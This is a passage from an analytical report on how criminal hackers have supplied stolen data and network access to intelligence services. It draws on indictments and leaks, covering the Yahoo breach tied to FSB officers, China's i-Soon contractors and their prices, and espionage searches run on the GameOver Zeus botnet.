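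Sushchin was also spying on the bank where he worked. In April 2015 he sent Dokuchaev a list of email accounts belonging to its staff and their relatives, and picked out one employee as the "main target". He forwarded an email from that man's wife with the comment "this may be of some use". Six months later the two officers wrote a fake message from the Russian tax service to trick one of the bank's senior managers. The indictment does not establish whether the FSB wanted to watch an important bank or an officer wanted to make money from its secrets.

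### What Belan got in return

Prosecutors describe no payment from the officers to Belan. His main reward was apparently his freedom, since he lived in Russia, where the FSB could have arrested him at any time. He could also keep whatever he made from Yahoo's users.

On July 25, 2016, Dokuchaev also allegedly sent Belan details of the FSB's own investigations and methods, including its use of informants against hackers whose servers were too well hidden for other kinds of surveillance. Knowing this would give a hacker good reason to be more wary of his associates. Prosecutors argue that the information would also have helped Belan avoid police outside Russia.

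Russians call this kind of protection a *krysha*. A former Russian hacker told Eckel that a successful criminal who wants to stay out of jail may seek it himself, perhaps through "a friend of a friend". Nobody has published a threat or an offer from the officers in Belan's case. The power to arrest him could have pressured him without anyone mentioning it.

The only dated delivery of FSB information to Belan in the indictment was in July 2016. This was late in the relationship, more than a year and a half after the theft of the database. Prosecutors allege a wider pattern of help but give no other dates.

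### Karim Baratov, paid by the mailbox

The officers could open Yahoo accounts themselves, but many of their targets also used Google or a Russian provider. Dokuchaev hired Karim Baratov, a Kazakh-born Canadian in his early twenties, to get into those accounts.

Baratov ran an ordinary criminal business, which he advertised on Russian-language hacker-for-hire websites, according to the US Department of Justice's *Canadian Hacker Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Pleads Guilty*. He sent victims emails that seemed to come from their webmail provider and led them to type their passwords into a fake page. He showed the customer a screenshot of the open mailbox, then sent the password once he was paid. The screenshot partly solved Arrow's paradox by showing the customer that Baratov had access without giving that access away.

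Each kind of hacking helped with the other. On October 9, 2014, Dokuchaev used Yahoo's staff tool to take over the account of the head of a metals company in a country bordering Russia. The next day he asked Baratov for access to the Gmail account the man had listed as his recovery address and to more than 30 other Google accounts.

Baratov usually charged about $100, far less than some other states have paid. On November 16, 2015, Dokuchaev asked him for access to two accounts. Baratov delivered one password the next day, and Dokuchaev paid him $104.20.

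Dokuchaev ordered access to at least 80 accounts, but it is less clear how many Baratov opened. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that he was often successful, and in their announcement counted at least 18 victims at providers other than Yahoo. Yet only eight of the attempts worked, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia-Connected Hacker Sentenced to 5 Years in U.S. Prison*. The identity theft charges also list eight passwords, two of them for the same account. The payments suggest a higher figure. Dokuchaev allegedly paid Baratov at least $1,000 in money and other things of value in the year to April 2016, which would cover about ten mailboxes at the usual price, but the indictment lists six passwords for that year.

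Baratov did not know that he was working for the FSB, and prosecutors accepted this. Dokuchaev used an alias, and his 80 orders were less than 1 percent of Baratov's business; Baratov admitted hacking more than 11,000 accounts between 2010 and 2017. Judge Vince Chhabria noted that Baratov believed most of his customers were jealous lovers. This still concerned Chhabria, because jealous lovers have been known to beat people up.

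Baratov pleaded guilty in November 2017 to one count of conspiracy and eight of aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors asked for seven years and ten months, arguing that he hacked so indifferently that he was "hired as a proxy for the Russian FSB", according to Radio Farda. His lawyers asked for 45 months. In May 2018 Judge Chhabria sentenced him to five years, made up of 36 months for the conspiracy and 24 for the identity theft (US District Court's *Judgment in Criminal Case* (2018)). Baratov also had to pay a $250,000 fine, which took all his remaining assets, according to the US Department of Justice's *International Hacker-For-Hire Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Sentenced*.

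A state can therefore employ a criminal who does not know he is working for one. Maurer's definition of a proxy covers this case because it requires only the beneficiary to know what is happening. Asking criminals whether they have ever worked for a government would miss those who did so unknowingly.

### How much the plea confirms

Baratov admitted taking orders and money from a customer whom US investigators identified as Dokuchaev. He could not personally confirm that the customer was an FSB officer, and he worked on accounts outside Yahoo. His plea therefore adds little to the evidence for the most important allegation, that Belan gave the FSB a way into Yahoo.

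The other three are unlikely to stand trial. Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States and denied any official involvement, as SecurityWeek reported. The US Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. Dmitry Dokuchaev, et al*, lists court proceedings only for Baratov.

Even so, the allegations are more convincing than a bare government statement because they include exact dates, named defendants, the amount of one payment to the cent, and a technical test that Yahoo's engineers could check. Yahoo and Google cooperated with the investigation and would have been well placed to notice a serious mistake about their systems.

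The evidence is weaker on whom the officers were serving. The involvement of a senior colleague and the many political targets suggest official work. But two corrupt officers could have used the access for their own ends, and the surveillance of Sushchin's employer would fit either explanation. Parts of this case might belong in Healey's rogue grade.

### The treason cases

Russia did imprison Dokuchaev, but apparently not for hacking Yahoo. The FSB arrested him and Mikhailov for treason in December 2016, three months before the American charges became public. It also arrested Ruslan Stoyanov, an investigator at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, and Georgy Fomchenkov, an internet entrepreneur.

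All four were convicted in 2019. Mikhailov received 22 years, Stoyanov 14 and Fomchenkov seven. Dokuchaev, who pleaded guilty and testified against Mikhailov, received six years and lost his rank of major, according to Meduza's *Last suspect in Russian treason case gets six years in prison* (2019). The Russian Supreme Court upheld his conviction that July (Interfax's *Russian Supreme Court upholds ex-FSB officer Dokuchayev's treason conviction*). He left prison on parole in May 2021.

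The trials were secret, so most of what is known about the reasons for the convictions comes from leaks. Sources told the newspaper Kommersant that the men had sold confidential files to the FBI about Pavel Vrublevsky, the former head of the payments company Chronopay. Russian press reports, citing unnamed officials, said Mikhailov was paid $10 million. A security source told another newspaper, RBC, that Dokuchaev had partially pleaded guilty to passing evidence to foreign services "in an informal manner", which sounds more like unofficial police cooperation than a sale.

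The timing of the arrests encouraged a different theory, that the group had told the Americans about Russian military intelligence's hacking of the Democratic National Committee. Russian media reported this suspicion in 2017, but it never became part of the charges, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Cyber Expert Sentenced for Treason in FSB Scandal* (2019). Security researchers in both countries believed that Moscow meant the arrests as a signal in response to the American accusations of election hacking (Reuters' *Russia Sentences Cyber Experts to Long Jail Terms for Treason* (2019)).

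These accounts count against Nosik's picture of a single chain of command, because one part of the FSB was jailing the officers who allegedly ran hackers for another part. They don't help prove the Yahoo allegations. If Kommersant's sources were right, Center 18 officers were also willing to trade in police secrets. The officer who allegedly gave such secrets to Belan went to prison over secrets that reached the Americans.

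Dokuchaev may once have been in much the same position as Belan, if he was recruited under threat. The Moscow Times' *Second FSB Agent Arrested for Treason Revealed as Notorious Hacker* (2017) reports that RBC got this claim from an unverified source, who also identified Dokuchaev as the hacker "Forb". In 2004, Forb told a Russian newspaper that he stole from bank cards and hacked "on request", earning between $5,000 and $30,000 a month.

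Alexander Glazastikov, a member of the hacking group Shaltai-Boltai (Russian for Humpty Dumpty), described a similar bargain with the FSB. The group stole and published the emails of senior Russian officials and blackmailed some of them. In 2017, Glazastikov said the FSB had contacted the group's leader through intermediaries the year before and offered to leave the hackers alone if they kept it informed and let it veto what they published. He said they gave the FSB compromising material from hacked mailboxes. Russian media named Mikhailov as the officer behind the deal. However, Glazastikov had heard about the approach from the group's leader, and Russian investigators denied any connection between the group's case and the treason case.

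### Source code and the charge of economic espionage

Prosecutors also allege that in August 2015 Belan and the two officers stole the source code Yahoo used to create login cookies. They charged this as economic espionage, which in American law means stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. They brought the same charge over the user database and over information about how the account management tool worked.

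The group also installed a new cookie-forging program on Yahoo's network that month, so it probably wanted the code to get into mailboxes. Nothing in the indictment suggests that Russia planned to build a rival to Yahoo. Someone who stole an AI developer's model weights, by contrast, would have the product itself.

emptywheel objects that most of the indictment describes ordinary spying, which American agencies also do. They too have collected email records in bulk, used one account to find others and targeted system administrators to get into networks. In 2015 alone, Yahoo gave the US government content from at least 40,000 accounts under foreign intelligence law, compared with the 6,500 that the Russian group opened over almost three years. If this is economic espionage, the post warns, Russia or China could charge American intelligence officers with the same crime.

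The numbers are only loosely comparable, because Yahoo was answering legal orders from its own government. American hacking of foreign companies would be a closer parallel, but there is no similar public count of it. The objection is strongest against the choice of charges. It excludes Belan's frauds and casts no doubt on whether he gave the officers access.

It even supports part of the prosecutors' case. If the officers were doing what intelligence services normally do, they were probably working for the FSB and not only for themselves. But this doesn't explain why the Nevada gambling official was a target.

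## Sales records: hackers who sold to governments

The FSB paid Karim Baratov about $100 for each mailbox he hacked. According to US prosecutors, two Chinese ministries paid the hacking company i-Soon at least a hundred times as much per mailbox. Most public information about sales of stolen data to states concerns China, because i-Soon's internal files were leaked in 2024 and US prosecutors have charged people at several similar companies. Two Western sellers, a soldier and a defence executive, had no government buyer who already knew them.

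### A company with a sales director

The i-Soon files appeared on the code-sharing website GitHub over the weekend of February 16, 2024. It is still unclear who took them or why. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis, described their authenticity as undecided, although they matched what researchers already knew about Chinese hacking. Two i-Soon employees then told Associated Press journalists that the files were genuine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, and the chief analyst at Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, thought so too.

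In March 2025, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. It describes the same kinds of customers as the leaked files. This supports the leak, but the two sources may not be independent, because the files were public and American investigators could have read them. All ten defendants were still at large when the US Department of Justice announced the charges in *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*.

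i-Soon was an established business. In 2021 the government of Sichuan province listed it among the top 30 information security companies, as Krebs on Security (2024) reported. It had a sales director and at times more than 100 employees. According to the US Department of Justice, it took in tens of millions of dollars in about 2021, and its executives expected roughly $75 million a year by 2025.

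The company allegedly charged the two ministries $10,000 to $75,000 for each inbox, and extra for analysing the contents. Prosecutors don't explain the range or give a price for any particular victim.

i-Soon charged for the inboxes it "successfully hacked", so it probably bore the cost of its failures. In October 2017 its staff sent fake login links to more than 100 email accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own spy service, and got into none of them. The principal-agent argument predicts this kind of payment by result. It also predicts that states will keep the most sensitive targets for their own officers, and here i-Soon fits badly, because its targets included American intelligence staff and four Asian foreign ministries.

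Little of the money reached the people doing the hacking. According to CPO Magazine, they earned a little over double the Chinese minimum wage of roughly $300 to $400 a month. At that pay, the price of the cheapest inbox would have covered one employee's wages for about a year. The magazine also says that competition among many such companies for government contracts pushes down pay.

i-Soon also sold the means to hack without its help. Its tools cost between ¥30,000 and ¥800,000, or from about €3,500 to a little over €100,000, according to BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks*, an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service. Customers could buy them singly, in sets or on a one-year licence. One tool sent a victim a link and, if the victim clicked, downloaded the whole Gmail account. Prosecutors allege that China's Ministry of Public Security used it to open the work email of an employee at a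 Manhattan newspaper. i-Soon trained the ministry's staff as well. Like the FSB officers at Yahoo, its customers were learning to open mailboxes themselves.

### Orders and offers

The indictment gives enough detail to compare i-Soon's ordered thefts with its speculative ones.

Prosecutors describe orders against at least four victims: a New York newspaper, a dissident living in the United States, a Texas group that campaigns for religious freedom in China, and a Hong Kong newspaper. The officials regarded all four as hostile to the government. When prosecutors name the agency behind an order, it is always the Ministry of Public Security, which handles policing and political security.

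Some of these orders involved access or data that one side already had. In May 2017 Wang Liyu, a police officer in Chengdu, gave i-Soon the administrator's username and password for the New York newspaper's website, so here the access passed from the state to the hackers. That September another officer, Sheng Jing, wanted to know which computers inside China had visited the site, to help find dissidents. i-Soon already had the records from an earlier break-in and sold the ministry a spreadsheet.

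In February 2017, i-Soon copied the email of the Hong Kong newspaper's managing director on police orders and delivered it to Wang. Three months later, it gave data from the same account to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors don't report whether that ministry paid, but the handoff shows that a customer who orders a theft may not be the only one to receive the data.

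The speculative thefts had less certain results. Prosecutors describe six sets of victims whose mailboxes i-Soon or its staff offered to officials after somebody had already broken in:

- a large American religious organisation, where i-Soon had access to about 200 email addresses
- the New York State Assembly
- employees of a religious leader living outside China and the United States
- the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India and South Korea, which count as three

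Only the Taiwanese case is clearly a completed sale. In that case, i-Soon's chief operating officer, Chen Cheng, sold the Ministry of State Security access to several inboxes in June 2018. The ministry wanted them because they held correspondence with the US State Department. Prosecutors allege that Chen "sold or attempted to sell" an Indian inbox in 2022, which suggests that they don't know whether the sale went through, and they may have missed other sales.

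i-Soon used samples to attract buyers. Its staff had stolen emails from at least one New York State Assembly account in July 2022, and offered them to several branch offices of the Ministry of State Security. To interest the officers, they showed them an email to a member of the Assembly from followers of a religious group banned in China. A good sample can solve Arrow's paradox, but prosecutors do not report that anyone bought the rest.

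Access can also be lost before anyone pays for it. In late 2022 Chen, who had by then left i-Soon, tried to sell the Ministry of State Security access to South Korean foreign ministry inboxes. An associate had got into them earlier and sent him samples, but never managed to get back in. Anyone reselling access has to find a buyer quickly, because a lost login is worth nothing, while copied files would still have had some value.

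i-Soon had a great advantage in this trade, because the 43 or more bureaus it worked with sometimes operated independently. If one office refused, the company could ask another. The same associate had also broken into the Taiwanese and Indian ministries, and he apparently relied on Chen to find the customer.

### Yin Kecheng and his broker

Zhou Shuai, a Shanghai businessman, allegedly made a career of finding buyers for stolen data and network access. He and the hacker Yin Kecheng are the defendants in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* of 2023, which covers break-ins from June 2018 to November 2020. Prosecutors unsealed it at the same time as the i-Soon charges. Yin's alleged role was mostly to break into networks, and Zhou's was to sell the data or the access.

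Zhou was a member of the Green Army, a nationalist hacking group, according to a book on Chinese hackers quoted in an FBI agent's affidavit (US Department of Justice, 2025). In the late 1990s he introduced its members to an investor who persuaded them to go commercial. i-Soon's chief executive, Wu Haibo, was an early member of the same group, according to the French security company HarfangLab.

Yin seems to have been more interested in money. In September 2013 he told an associate that he wanted to "break into a big target" so he could afford a car, Courthouse News reported. In other messages from that year he wrote about satisfying his "boss" and trading material with other "offices" that hacked. The FBI agent takes this as a sign that Yin worked in an industry of outwardly legitimate technology companies.

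The 2023 indictment lists seven American victims, including a defence contractor, a law firm, a hospital system and a think tank on defence policy. The hackers also took data from a foreign conglomerate after searching folders with names such as "electro-magnetic weapons" and "Warship Design Centers". Zhou discussed stolen material that he believed concerned an American attack helicopter. He and his partners talked about prices, but prosecutors did not publish any.

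The costs are better documented. Prosecutors list about $466 in bitcoin payments for rented servers in 2019. The FBI connects four web addresses, which cost $21.44, to Yin's later hacking. The victims of the 2018 to 2020 break-ins spent millions of dollars on repairs.

The buyers of the data are harder to identify. The indictment mentions only "customers". The FBI affidavit identifies i-Soon as one of the buyers and adds that Zhou worked for a time in i-Soon's strategic consulting division. A file that Yin stole could therefore pass through Zhou and then i-Soon before it reached a ministry, and Yin might never learn where it went. The US Department of Justice alleges on the FBI's wanted poster for the two men that only some of their customers were connected to the Chinese government or military.

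The strongest evidence of state direction is from 2020, when Zhou "appeared to be working from a set of intelligence requirements", according to the US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*. The requirements covered telecommunications data, border crossing records, and information on public servants, media staff and people who study religion, in the United States, Russia and Western Europe. American officials judge that the requirements almost certainly came from the Chinese intelligence services, but haven't published them. Early in 2021, Zhou brokered the sale of documents from an American defence contractor.

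A hacker with a list like this knows what the state wants but not whom to steal it from, so a theft based on the list falls between an ordered theft and a speculative one. The dates in the indictment do not show whether the customer or the break-in came first. Prosecutors give each of Zhou's deals a period that begins on either July 4, 2019, or January 16, 2020, and ends on November 17, 2020. Those dates are probably the limits of the messages prosecutors obtained, not the dates of individual sales.

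Investigators traced Zhou and Yin through their payments for servers. Zhou hid his location behind rented servers, but paid for many of them with credit cards in his own name and one in his wife's. The money for several of Yin's server accounts came from an account registered to him. The FBI used those server accounts to connect him to the late 2024 hack of the US Treasury Department, in which the intruders reached staff workstations and unclassified documents. The US government has offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of either man.

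### Xu Zewei and Hafnium

Xu Zewei is the only one of these Chinese hackers to have appeared in an American court. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him in April 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. Cluley (2026) reported in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* that Xu pleaded not guilty in Houston and insists that the Italians detained the wrong man.

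Prosecutors allege that Xu worked for the company Shanghai Powerock and took instructions from the Shanghai bureau of the Ministry of State Security. On February 19, 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading, he told an officer that he had hacked a university in Texas. Three days later the officer asked for the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents. Officers could evidently choose some targets after learning where a contractor had got in.

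Xu and a colleague, Zhang Yu, are also charged with taking part in the Hafnium campaign, which exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software. The FBI says the group compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. On February 28, 2021, Xu reported his successes to one officer, who told him to get a list of other successful break-ins from a second officer. The officers' bureau was apparently collecting access from several hackers and sharing it among them.

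Prosecutors do not give a price in the announcement, but they do describe how they think the business works. They say companies like Powerock break into whatever they can, then look for information to sell to the government, directly or through others. Much of what these companies steal doesn't interest any ministry, so they sell it to other buyers. If that is right, stolen data also flows from the state's contractors into the private market. However, prosecutors are describing the industry as a whole and give no example from Xu's case.

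### Private theft by the state's hackers

In 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese hackers whom researchers had tracked as APT41, a group that stole from video game companies on the side. Prosecutors also charged two Malaysian businessmen with helping to sell the stolen virtual money and goods. Three of the hackers came from a company called Chengdu 404. One of the three had boasted of ties to the Ministry of State Security and believed those ties protected him.

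Chengdu 404 and i-Soon faced each other in court over a software contract. CPO Magazine reports that the leaked files also show i-Soon working directly with members of APT41.

The hackers did not need a government buyer for the virtual coins, so the game thefts are weak evidence of handoffs but support Egloff's account of semi-state actors.

Another pair of hackers came closer to mixing espionage with extortion. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of Li Xiaoyu and a partner accuses them of stealing trade secrets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for the Ministry of State Security, which allegedly helped them. At least once, they allegedly went back to a company whose source code they had stolen and threatened to publish it unless the company paid. Prosecutors describe the hackers' work for themselves and for the ministry as separate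 jobs, and the passage on the ransom demand does not claim that the ministry also received that source code.

### A soldier and an executive

Of the hackers described here, Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier stationed in South Korea, comes closest to being an extortionist who tried to sell to a spy. He took part in hacking telephone companies and demanded $500,000 from one of them. Prosecutors wrote in a 2025 court filing that in November 2024 he also tried to sell stolen data by emailing an address he believed belonged to a foreign country's military intelligence service. Days after the correspondence, he searched the web for "can hacking be treason".

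Prosecutors did not name the country or report that anyone paid. Security researchers had worked out that the hacker behind one of Wagenius's online names was probably an American soldier, and federal agents arrested him that December. He pleaded guilty in two cases in 2025, to offences that included extortion. Prosecutors did not charge him with the attempted sale. They alleged it when arguing to keep him in jail, so his pleas do not confirm it.

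Wagenius had an email address that he hoped was the right one, and he couldn't be sure that the person answering wasn't an American agent. Chen Cheng of i-Soon, by contrast, could telephone officers who had bought from him before.

Peter Williams, an Australian, was the general manager of Trenchant, a part of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploits, the components of these tools that take advantage of software flaws. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. The US Treasury has since identified the broker as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it.

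Williams signed contracts that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, with further payments for technical support. He received about $1.3 million, which is about $160,000 per stolen component and less than 4 percent of the $35 million that prosecutors said his employer lost. He could profit at almost any price because he had not paid to develop the components.

When Williams's employer discovered a leak, it put him in charge of investigating it. He eventually admitted the sales to the FBI, pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026 to just over seven years in prison.

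The tools sold in this case were the victim's own data, so the sale could count as a handoff, although buying a hacking tool usually does not. Whether it counts depends on whether the broker then passed the components to the Russian intelligence services, and no public evidence shows that those services received them.

### What the goods cost

| Goods | Seller | Buyer | Price | Ordered in advance? |
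|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of one mailbox | i-Soon | Two Chinese ministries | About $10,000 to $75,000 | Sometimes |
| Access to Taiwanese foreign ministry mailboxes | i-Soon, through an associate | Ministry of State Security | Not published | No order alleged |
| New York State Assembly emails | i-Soon | Offered to several state security offices | No sale alleged | No order alleged |
| Defence contractor's documents | Zhou Shuai | Not named | Not published | Unclear, but he had a list of wanted data |
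| Covid researchers' mailboxes | Xu Zewei, for Powerock | Shanghai state security bureau | Not published | Yes |
| Stolen data | Cameron Wagenius | Offered to a supposed foreign military intelligence service | No sale known | No |
| Eight or more exploit components | Peter Williams | Russian broker | About $1.3 million received | Not known |

Two of the seven rows contain a price that somebody paid, and one of those two sellers dealt with a private broker. The i-Soon range is therefore the only public price in these cases for stolen data sold directly to a government. It is a poor guide to the going rate because it covers seven years, dozens of local offices and victims of very different importance, and some of the money may have paid for entertaining officials or for bribes.

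The cases suggest how contractors' work differs from resellers'. Xu's customer could redirect him as he went, while a reseller has to prove that the goods are real and close the deal in time. The clearest successful resale to a state was that of the Taiwanese mailboxes, which went through i-Soon, already a contractor. Its contract work seems to have given it the contacts it needed to resell.

Maurer's and Healey's schemes are harder to apply when the same two parties can move from an order to a speculative offer and back within a year. For the same reason, counting companies as contractors or resellers would be misleading. It is better to classify each theft separately, although for many of the thefts in these files nobody has published who made the first approach.

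### Who gets caught

These sellers are unlikely to be typical, because investigators were able to trace or arrest them. Zhou used an American hosting company and his own bank cards. Xu travelled to Italy. Wagenius worked for the American military and Williams for an American defence company, so the FBI could arrest them directly. A seller who stays at home, rents servers elsewhere and pays through strangers may never appear in an indictment.

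Contractors are probably also overrepresented in the record. A company that serves dozens of offices for years accumulates invoices and chat logs that an underpaid employee might leak. A criminal who sells one archive to one officer leaves only a few messages, which both have reason to delete. Wagenius's attempted sale came to light because the FBI was already investigating him for extortion. If he had only made a quiet sale, there might have been no investigation.

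American prosecutors also choose cases with American victims and evidence they can reveal in public, and in the Chinese cases they have a diplomatic reason to emphasise the government's role. The i-Soon leak is a useful check on their claims because it contains the company's own records. However, some of the files are sales material, and a company trying to impress officials may claim more break-ins than it achieved.

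Most of the Chinese sellers worked for registered companies, which is the biggest limit on what we can learn from these cases about ransomware gangs. i-Soon was on a provincial government's list of leading firms. In one of Zhou's accounts, the FBI found a photograph of the business licence for his company, Shanghai Heiying. These companies could approach officials openly because selling to the government was their business, and one of the ministries that bought from them was in charge of the police.

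i-Soon's prices show that some officials will pay well for a foreign diplomat's mailbox. An extortion gang might not get the same price, because an intelligence officer who learns what it has stolen might demand the files for nothing.

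## Traces on criminal servers: GameOver Zeus and DanaBot

Investigators obtained records from the servers behind two Russian-run banking botnets, GameOver Zeus and DanaBot, and found signs that somebody had used both to look for government secrets. Extortion gangs choose their victims at least partly by how much they can pay, but a botnet operator gets whoever opens an infected email, including some employees of foreign ministries and police forces.

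Criminals leave these records on their servers while they work and don't expect outsiders to read them, so there is less reason to suspect boasting or salesmanship than in i-Soon's files. But server logs usually record what somebody typed and seldom show who asked for it.

### What a banking botnet collects

GameOver Zeus was a late version of Zeus, a program that someone calling himself Slavik wrote to steal from online bank accounts. It ran from September 2011 until police and security companies shut it down in mid-2014. American prosecutors then identified Slavik as a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, and charged him. The main public source on the use of GameOver Zeus for spying is *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), a paper from the Dutch security company Fox-IT. The paper estimated that Slavik's gang had stolen about $100 million, much of it from companies' bank accounts.

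When a victim opened their bank's website, the program altered the page before the browser displayed it, adding requests for any extra codes the thieves needed. The victim then saw a "Please wait..." message while a gang member logged in and moved the money.

To do this, the program recorded keystrokes and whatever the victim submitted to websites, and it copied passwords saved in some other programs. It therefore collected a great deal of data that had nothing to do with banks. Sandee believes the gang collected between 20 and 30 terabytes from 2009 to 2014, a period that includes earlier versions of Zeus. At two kilobytes per page of plain text, 20 terabytes would fill ten billion pages, so anyone who wanted something other than bank logins had to search for it.

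The gang's control panel let operators search everything the infected computers had sent in and send commands to chosen machines, such as all those in one country. The gang used these commands to install CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program that existed only in English. Most of the botnets that spread CryptoLocker sent it only to computers in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

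Sandee writes that the spying searches ran on the victims' computers. This would let a searcher find files on disk that had never passed through a browser. Suppose a clerk in a defence ministry opens a fake invoice at work. A bank thief would want the money in her account, but someone searching every infected computer in her country for "top secret" could find matching files on hers without knowing she exists.

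GameOver Zeus consisted of up to 27 separate botnets on one shared network, each with its own server, though the gang hardly used some of them and kept others for testing. Sandee gives an average of about 200,000 infected computers at any one time over nearly three years. Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist* puts the peak, in 2012 and 2013, at between 500,000 and a million, which doesn't necessarily conflict with Sandee's average.

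### What somebody searched for

Most of the botnets were used for fraud, but Sandee found that a few were used for espionage. One focused on Georgia and Turkey. Another was an ordinary fraud botnet until Ukraine got a more pro-Western government. Its operator then infected many computers in Ukraine and searched them for politically sensitive information.

Some of the searches were for particular people and included email addresses at Georgia's foreign intelligence service and interior ministry, Turkey's foreign ministry, and a Turkish police unit called KOM. Sandee counted 106 Georgian entries and 11 Turkish ones. These figures probably cover only names and contact details, because he prints several dozen Turkish keywords.

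Other searches were for subjects and secrecy markings. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), the slides for a conference talk by Fox-IT, the security company CrowdStrike and the FBI, gives English translations of some of them. The Turkish searches included "russian mercenaries syria". The Georgian searches included "intelligence krasnodar". Krasnodar is a region of southern Russia that borders Georgia's breakaway territory of Abkhazia. The Ukrainian searches included "top secret" and "federal security service", the full name of the FSB.

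Several of these searches would have turned up what other governments knew about Russia, which would interest a service that hunts foreign spies.

The searcher typed several of the Turkish terms both with and without the special Turkish letters, presumably to catch more files. But the language is clumsy. The phrase for arms deliveries means "armed delivery", and one of the Ukrainian phrases joins a masculine adjective to a neuter noun. The searcher was probably translating from another language, and might have been working from an officer's list or been a Russian criminal using an online dictionary.

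Sandee reports the searches but not what they found. No public evidence shows that any computer returned a secret document or that anybody gave one to a Russian officer. The servers therefore show, at most, an attempt to collect material for a handoff.

Outsiders also can't check the original logs, and Fox-IT, which sells information about criminals to banks, masked the names of the people in the searches. According to KrebsOnSecurity, an American cybercrime news site, Fox-IT had secretly gained access to a server that a gang member rented for launching attacks, and found chats between the gang's leaders on it. An FBI agent presented the findings alongside Sandee, so it is unlikely that Fox-IT made up anything significant.

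### From the searches to Bogachev

The case against Bogachev has several steps, and some are much firmer than others.

The evidence identifying Evgeniy Bogachev as the gang's administrator is relatively strong. The conference slides show that someone logged in to the gang's website as its administrator on September 29, 2011, from an internet address that also appears in the login records of a personal account in Bogachev's name. Two people can share an address if both connect through the same rented server, but the investigators had also compared other records, including registrations and posts on criminal forums.

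Sandee then connects Slavik to the searches, writing that Slavik had set up the servers behind the spying botnets and had full access to them. Slavik was also the one who sent updates and new settings to the infected computers, which required a private digital key.

The searches also had little criminal use. A bank thief gains nothing from a document about mercenaries in Syria. A criminal might watch KOM, the Turkish police department for smuggling and organised crime, for his own safety, but this can't explain the interest in Georgian intelligence staff.

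Finally, the subjects matched Russian interests. Russia had fought a war with Georgia in 2008, supported the Syrian government and seized Crimea in 2014. However, Sandee writes that the Ukrainian botnet changed its purpose after the change of government, which came in February 2014, but he dates the Ukrainian keywords he lists to 2013. Either somebody was searching for Ukrainian secrets before the crisis or one of the dates is wrong. He also thinks the spying probably began before September 2011, on an earlier version of Zeus.

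Some searches were for information from members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Sandee takes this as a sign of an economic motive. Russia, a large oil exporter outside OPEC, would have wanted such information, but so would any oil trader. Of all the searches, these are the weakest evidence of a state client.

Sandee concludes that Slavik was "quite likely" involved in more than the crime ring. He adds that the spying might have earned Slavik protection, which would help explain why nobody had arrested him, but he calls this "speculation".

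News reports of the talk were less cautious. SecurityWeek's *GameOver Zeus Gang Leader Engaged in Espionage* (2015) presented the spying as fact in its headline, although the article said only that Slavik had "presumably" run the searches. Computertrends' *GameOver ZeuS criminals spied on Turkey, Georgia, Ukraine and OPEC* reported that the gang had spied "on behalf of Russia", and attributed this to the talk. The speakers may have said this aloud, but their slides do not name a client.

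The United States offered $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's capture. His freedom is weak evidence that Russia specially protects him, because its constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens and its authorities tolerate many other hackers.

### The American searches

In March 2017 The New York Times reported that Russian intelligence had "piggybacked" on Bogachev's botnet, according to Engadget's *Russia used a cybercriminal's botnet for a spying campaign* (2017). Searches between 2011 and 2014 included the English terms "top secret" and "Department of Defense". Somebody had also looked for documents on American support for Syrian rebels.

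This adds the United States to the list of targets. The search terms can't establish that the botnet had infected any computers belonging to the American government or its contractors, although Engadget infers that it had. Anybody can search 200,000 computers for "top secret" without knowing whether any of them holds a secret file.

Ukrainian officials made the most direct accusation, that Bogachev worked "under the supervision of a special unit of the FSB". Ukraine's security services know the FSB well and may have had good sources, but Ukraine was also in an armed conflict with Russia, and Engadget mentions no evidence from the officials. The US government was more restrained. When it sanctioned Bogachev and Alexsey Belan, of the Yahoo case, in December 2016, it accused both men of theft for private gain.

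### Ordered, offered or borrowed

The searches for named intelligence staff would make sense if Bogachev was acting on orders. Some of the addresses, such as the Georgian service's general administrative mailbox, may have been easy to find, but a bank thief would have had little reason to collect over a hundred Georgian entries. The spying also lasted for years and moved between countries as Russian concerns did, which suggests a customer with changing needs. But nobody has published an order, and there is nothing here comparable to the dated requests from an FSB officer that prosecutors had in the Yahoo case.

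Bogachev may instead have approached the state. He could have noticed that some of his infected computers were in ministries, then looked for material he could sell or trade for protection. i-Soon's staff sometimes worked this way. A broad search for "top secret" is consistent with someone who doesn't yet know what he has, and commercial buyers might also have wanted the OPEC material. Both accounts could be true at different times. A criminal might bring an officer a few interesting documents and leave with a list of names to search for.

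Somebody else may also have run the searches. A different person or group managed each of the 27 botnets. Slavik was not an expert in Linux, the operating system on many servers, and hired outsiders to set up and secure some of his. Fox-IT's secret access shows that a stranger could get into at least one of the gang's machines. An intelligence officer could have rented a botnet under a false name, much as Dmitry Dokuchaev hired Karim Baratov, or broken in and taken one over, as state groups have done with other criminal botnets. The contact may also have been another member of the gang, since Bogachev's early circle included Maksim Yakubets, whom American officials later accused of working for the FSB.

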